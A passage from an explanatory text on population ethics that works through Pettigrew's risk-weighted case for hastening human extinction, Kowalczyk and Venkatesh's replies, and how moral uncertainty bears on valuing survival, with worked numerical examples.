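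Anthis objects that the argument is circular. People who doubt that survival is good mostly doubt that humanity will use its power well, yet the argument assumes that humanity would use the option of extinction well. He also denies that survival keeps that option open, because no one could shut down a civilisation once it had sent self-copying probes to other stars. He grants that the argument is stronger if the danger of extinction is very near and the people who survive it will be in control afterwards, and that surviving civilisations can differ from each other in more ways than extinct ones can.

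Even where people keep control, they may not need extinction to avoid a dystopia. A society united and well-meaning enough to end itself peacefully to spare its descendants a dystopia could probably prevent the dystopia in some other way. The ability to change course is therefore valuable, which is a reason to protect free institutions as well as to survive.

### Giving bad outcomes more than their probability

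The calculations so far have used expected value, but the philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative called risk-weighted expected utility theory. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, introduces it with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She is sure to see 49 new species at one reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second has the higher expected number, 50, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

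The theory allows this by using a function r that turns probabilities into weights. The function rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. To value a gamble between two outcomes, we take the value of the worse one and add r(p) times the possible gain, where p is the chance of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the result is the expected value. If r(p) = p², an even chance of a gain gets a weight of only 0.25, so the birdwatcher values the second reserve at 25 species.

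For a gamble between Flourishing and Dystopia, the risk-weighted value of survival is

-1000 + 3000 × r(p).

At even odds, survival has an expected value of +500, but with r(p) = p² its risk-weighted value is -1000 + 750 = -250. Survival then breaks even when p² is one third, so the probability of a good future, p, has to be about 58% instead of 33%. Adding a critical level of 5 raises the break-even probability to about 71%.

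Risk weighting differs from giving suffering extra weight, because Dystopia is still worth -1000 and Flourishing 2000, and the ranking of the seven worlds doesn't change. It also penalises gambles in which nobody suffers. An even chance of Flourishing or Mediocre has an expected value of 1100, but its risk-weighted value is 200 + 0.25 × 1800 = 650.

### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

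Pettigrew applies the theory to a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. He considers four outcomes and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Outcome | What happens | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
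| Long happy future | Ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mixed future | Humanity has a long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, after mediocre lives | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long miserable future | Ten billion people at a time suffer constantly for a billion years | -10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

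In this model, non-existence has a value of zero, and extinction has a value of 10^4 because people live for up to a century before it happens. Each charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion. Lowering the probability of extinction therefore makes both the happy and the miserable future slightly more likely.

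The Happy Future Fund has by far the higher expected value. The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, and the donation adds the equivalent of about a billion years of wonderful life. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

The ranking reverses for a moderately risk-averse donor. Pettigrew models this aversion with r(p) = p^1.5, which makes an even chance of seeing 100 new species about as good as seeing 35 for certain. The weight of the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation, which makes both less likely.

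Pettigrew then draws two conclusions. The weaker one is that if morality tells people which outcomes are good but lets them use their own attitude to risk, risk-averse donors should support extinction. The stronger one extends this to everybody. Pettigrew imagines the leader of eight roped climbers who must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm other people, the more cautious among them should get extra weight. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who enjoys risk should choose cautiously on their behalf.

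He tests the result by changing the model. With the exponent at 1.5 or more, it holds for any initial probability of extinction. It also holds if the happy future is somewhat more valuable, as it might be if it contained great art and science as well as pleasure. At an exponent of 1.5, the happy future would have to be about two and a half times as valuable to reverse the result. The result is less stable if both charities also spend money on improving any surviving future. The Happy Future Fund then soon wins at an exponent of 1.5, though not at 2.

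Two other assumptions matter a great deal. If the long miserable future had a probability of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the exponent would have to exceed about 1.94, instead of about 1.41, for the Quiet End Foundation to come out ahead. Nobody could use evidence to distinguish between these two probabilities.

The value of the mixed future matters even more, because its probability is 99%. It is worth only 10^11, the same as ten years of wonderful life for the present population. Over a billion years, that makes an average year of life worth a hundred-millionth of a wonderful one. If the mixed future were worth seventy of those wonderful years instead of ten, the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice at an exponent of 1.5. So the argument works only if the mixed future is worth almost nothing, and someone who thinks ordinary life is clearly worth living can accept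 Pettigrew's theory of risk without accepting his conclusion.

Pettigrew expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the premises. He remains agnostic and doesn't ask anyone to redirect their donations.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make three replies. They first deny that we should usually adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If someone's caution is only a personal judgement about how to pursue their goals, we have little reason to adopt it unless we are their legal proxy or elected representative. If the caution instead reflects what is in their interest, it conflicts with impartiality.

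In their example, Ann and Bob share a pattern of preferences that Buchak's theory allows. Both prefer a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. But both prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. The table shows what each person gets under two policies.

| Chance | Policy A | Policy B |
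|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ann small, Bob large | Ann large, Bob small |
| 1% | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann nothing, Bob small |
| 98% | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann small, Bob nothing |

Ann and Bob both prefer policy A. Yet whatever happens, the two policies produce the same benefits, and the only possible difference is which person gets which benefit. So an impartial person should find the policies equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that Ann's and Bob's preferences don't match their interests, though they accept that someone could reject a different premise instead.

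Their other explanation of the climbing case is that the leader should turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent. This fits other cases better. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky operation that a patient has agreed to, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. But the explanation doesn't obviously help Pettigrew's opponents in the case of future people, who can't consent to anything.

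They next reply that the proposal breaks down when our choices determine who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child in her stable thirties, with a satisfactory life for certain. Whichever child she has is the only person affected. The earlier child would grow up cautious, and by that child's standards she should have waited. The later child would grow up fond of risk, and by that child's standards she shouldn't have waited. The proposal therefore implies that whichever option she chooses, she should have chosen the other.

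She could instead judge each option by the attitude to risk of the child it would produce. But suppose every possible child faces the same fifty-fifty gamble, and children become fond of risk in the city and cautious in the suburbs. The gamble looks better by the city child's standards, so on this approach she should move to the city even if life there would be slightly worse however the gamble turned out. Pettigrew anticipates part of this problem and says we should be cautious at least when every possible population would be cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition holds, and add that the puzzles return if the populations are cautious to different degrees.

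### Less drastic ways to avoid the worst

Their last reply is that even if we should be very risk-averse, it doesn't follow that we should hasten extinction. People could instead work directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. For any given reduction in the chance of a miserable future, it is better to shift that probability to a good future than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk.

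This holds for the seven worlds. Suppose the chances of Flourishing, Extinction and Dystopia are 80%, 10% and 10%. We start with Dystopia's -1000, add 1000 times the weight for getting at least Extinction, and add 2000 times the weight for getting Flourishing. With r(p) = p², those weights are 0.81 and 0.64, so the total is -1000 + 810 + 1280 = 1090. Moving one percentage point of probability from Dystopia to Extinction raises the total by about 18, while moving it to Flourishing raises the total by about 50.

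Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that realistic ways of hastening extinction would also make dystopia more likely. This is their reply to the claim that dystopias are so hard to prevent that extinction is the only reliable protection. Voluntary extinction would almost certainly fail because people want children. Other methods would involve war, climate change or reckless AI development, each of which could leave survivors in a worse world. Their argument is a strong practical objection to a Quiet End Foundation, but it doesn't show that preventing extinction is a good use of money for a risk-averse donor, who might instead spend everything on making the future better.

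Risk aversion also has a strange effect on option value. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets, ours and a neighbour. There is a 70% chance that all civilisations become utopias, worth +100 per planet, and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias, worth -100. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worth -2 for one planet, so a risk-averse humanity would choose extinction. It could die out now, or first wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation there. There is a 50% chance that it can.

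| Choice | Other planet a dystopia | Other planet empty | Other planet a utopia | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die out now | 30% | 0% | 70% | -2 |
| Wait, then die out | 15% | 50% | 35% | -15.5 |

Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia, but the theory ranks it lower because the new middle outcome takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. So wanting to avoid great suffering can be a reason to stay alive and help elsewhere, while wanting to avoid great risks can be a reason not to.

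### Uncertainty about which theory is right

People can be unsure about moral theories as well as about the future. One method treats theories like possible outcomes, multiplying the value each theory gives an option by our credence in that theory (how likely we think it is to be true) and adding up the results. Greaves and Ord argued in 2017 that this method tends to favour the total view, or critical-level views, when enough lives are at stake, and that it can do so even if we think those views are probably false.

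A comparison with the average view shows why. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of +22, and we can add N people at +20. On the total view, adding them is worth 20N. On the average view, it is bad because it lowers the average, though never by more than 2. To compare the two views we need a common unit, so suppose that on both, raising one existing person's welfare by 1 is worth 1. The loss on the average view can then never exceed 200 billion.

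Suppose our credence is 1% in the total view and 99% in the average view. With a billion added people, the total view contributes +200 million and the average view about -1.96 billion, so we should not add them. With 10^16 added people, the total view contributes 2 × 10^15 and the average view only about -2 × 10^11. The total view outweighs the average view once there are more than about 890 billion added people.

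Even on the total view, survival isn't worth the risk if the chance of Flourishing is below one third. The argument also doesn't show that the total view outweighs every rival, because on some other views the stakes grow with the population too. Suppose we divide our credence equally between the total view and negative utilitarianism with pure lives, and a unit of suffering is equally bad on both. Survival then breaks even at a 50% chance of Flourishing, however many people there are. If a unit of suffering is ten times as bad on negative utilitarianism as on the total view, the break-even chance is about 85%. Neither theory determines which of these two exchange rates is right.

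Views on which no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering are even harder to include. If we represent such a view by giving extreme suffering infinite negative value, even a tiny credence in it outweighs everything else. Someone who follows the total view because its stakes are larger needs a reason not to follow this view on the same grounds.

To compare options by expected value, we only need the moral views to share a unit, but some other methods also need them to share a zero. Suppose survival would certainly lead to Unequal, and we are again evenly divided between the total view and negative utilitarianism. Unequal is worth +400 on the total view and -500 on negative utilitarianism, and Extinction is worth 0 on both. The expected value of survival is -50, so Extinction is better by 50. If we add 1000 to both of the negative utilitarian values, survival is worth 450 and Extinction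 500, so Extinction is still better by 50.

The same change reverses the answer for someone who is risk-averse about which theory is true. With r(p) = p², survival is at first worth -500 + 0.25 × 900 = -275, which is worse than Extinction's 0. After the change, survival is worth 400 + 0.25 × 100 = 425, which is better than Extinction's 0 + 0.25 × 1000 = 250. The change doesn't affect the unit or either theory's ranking of the two worlds. A risk-averse person therefore has to decide whether an empty world is equally good on both theories, and assigning Extinction a value of zero on both doesn't settle that.
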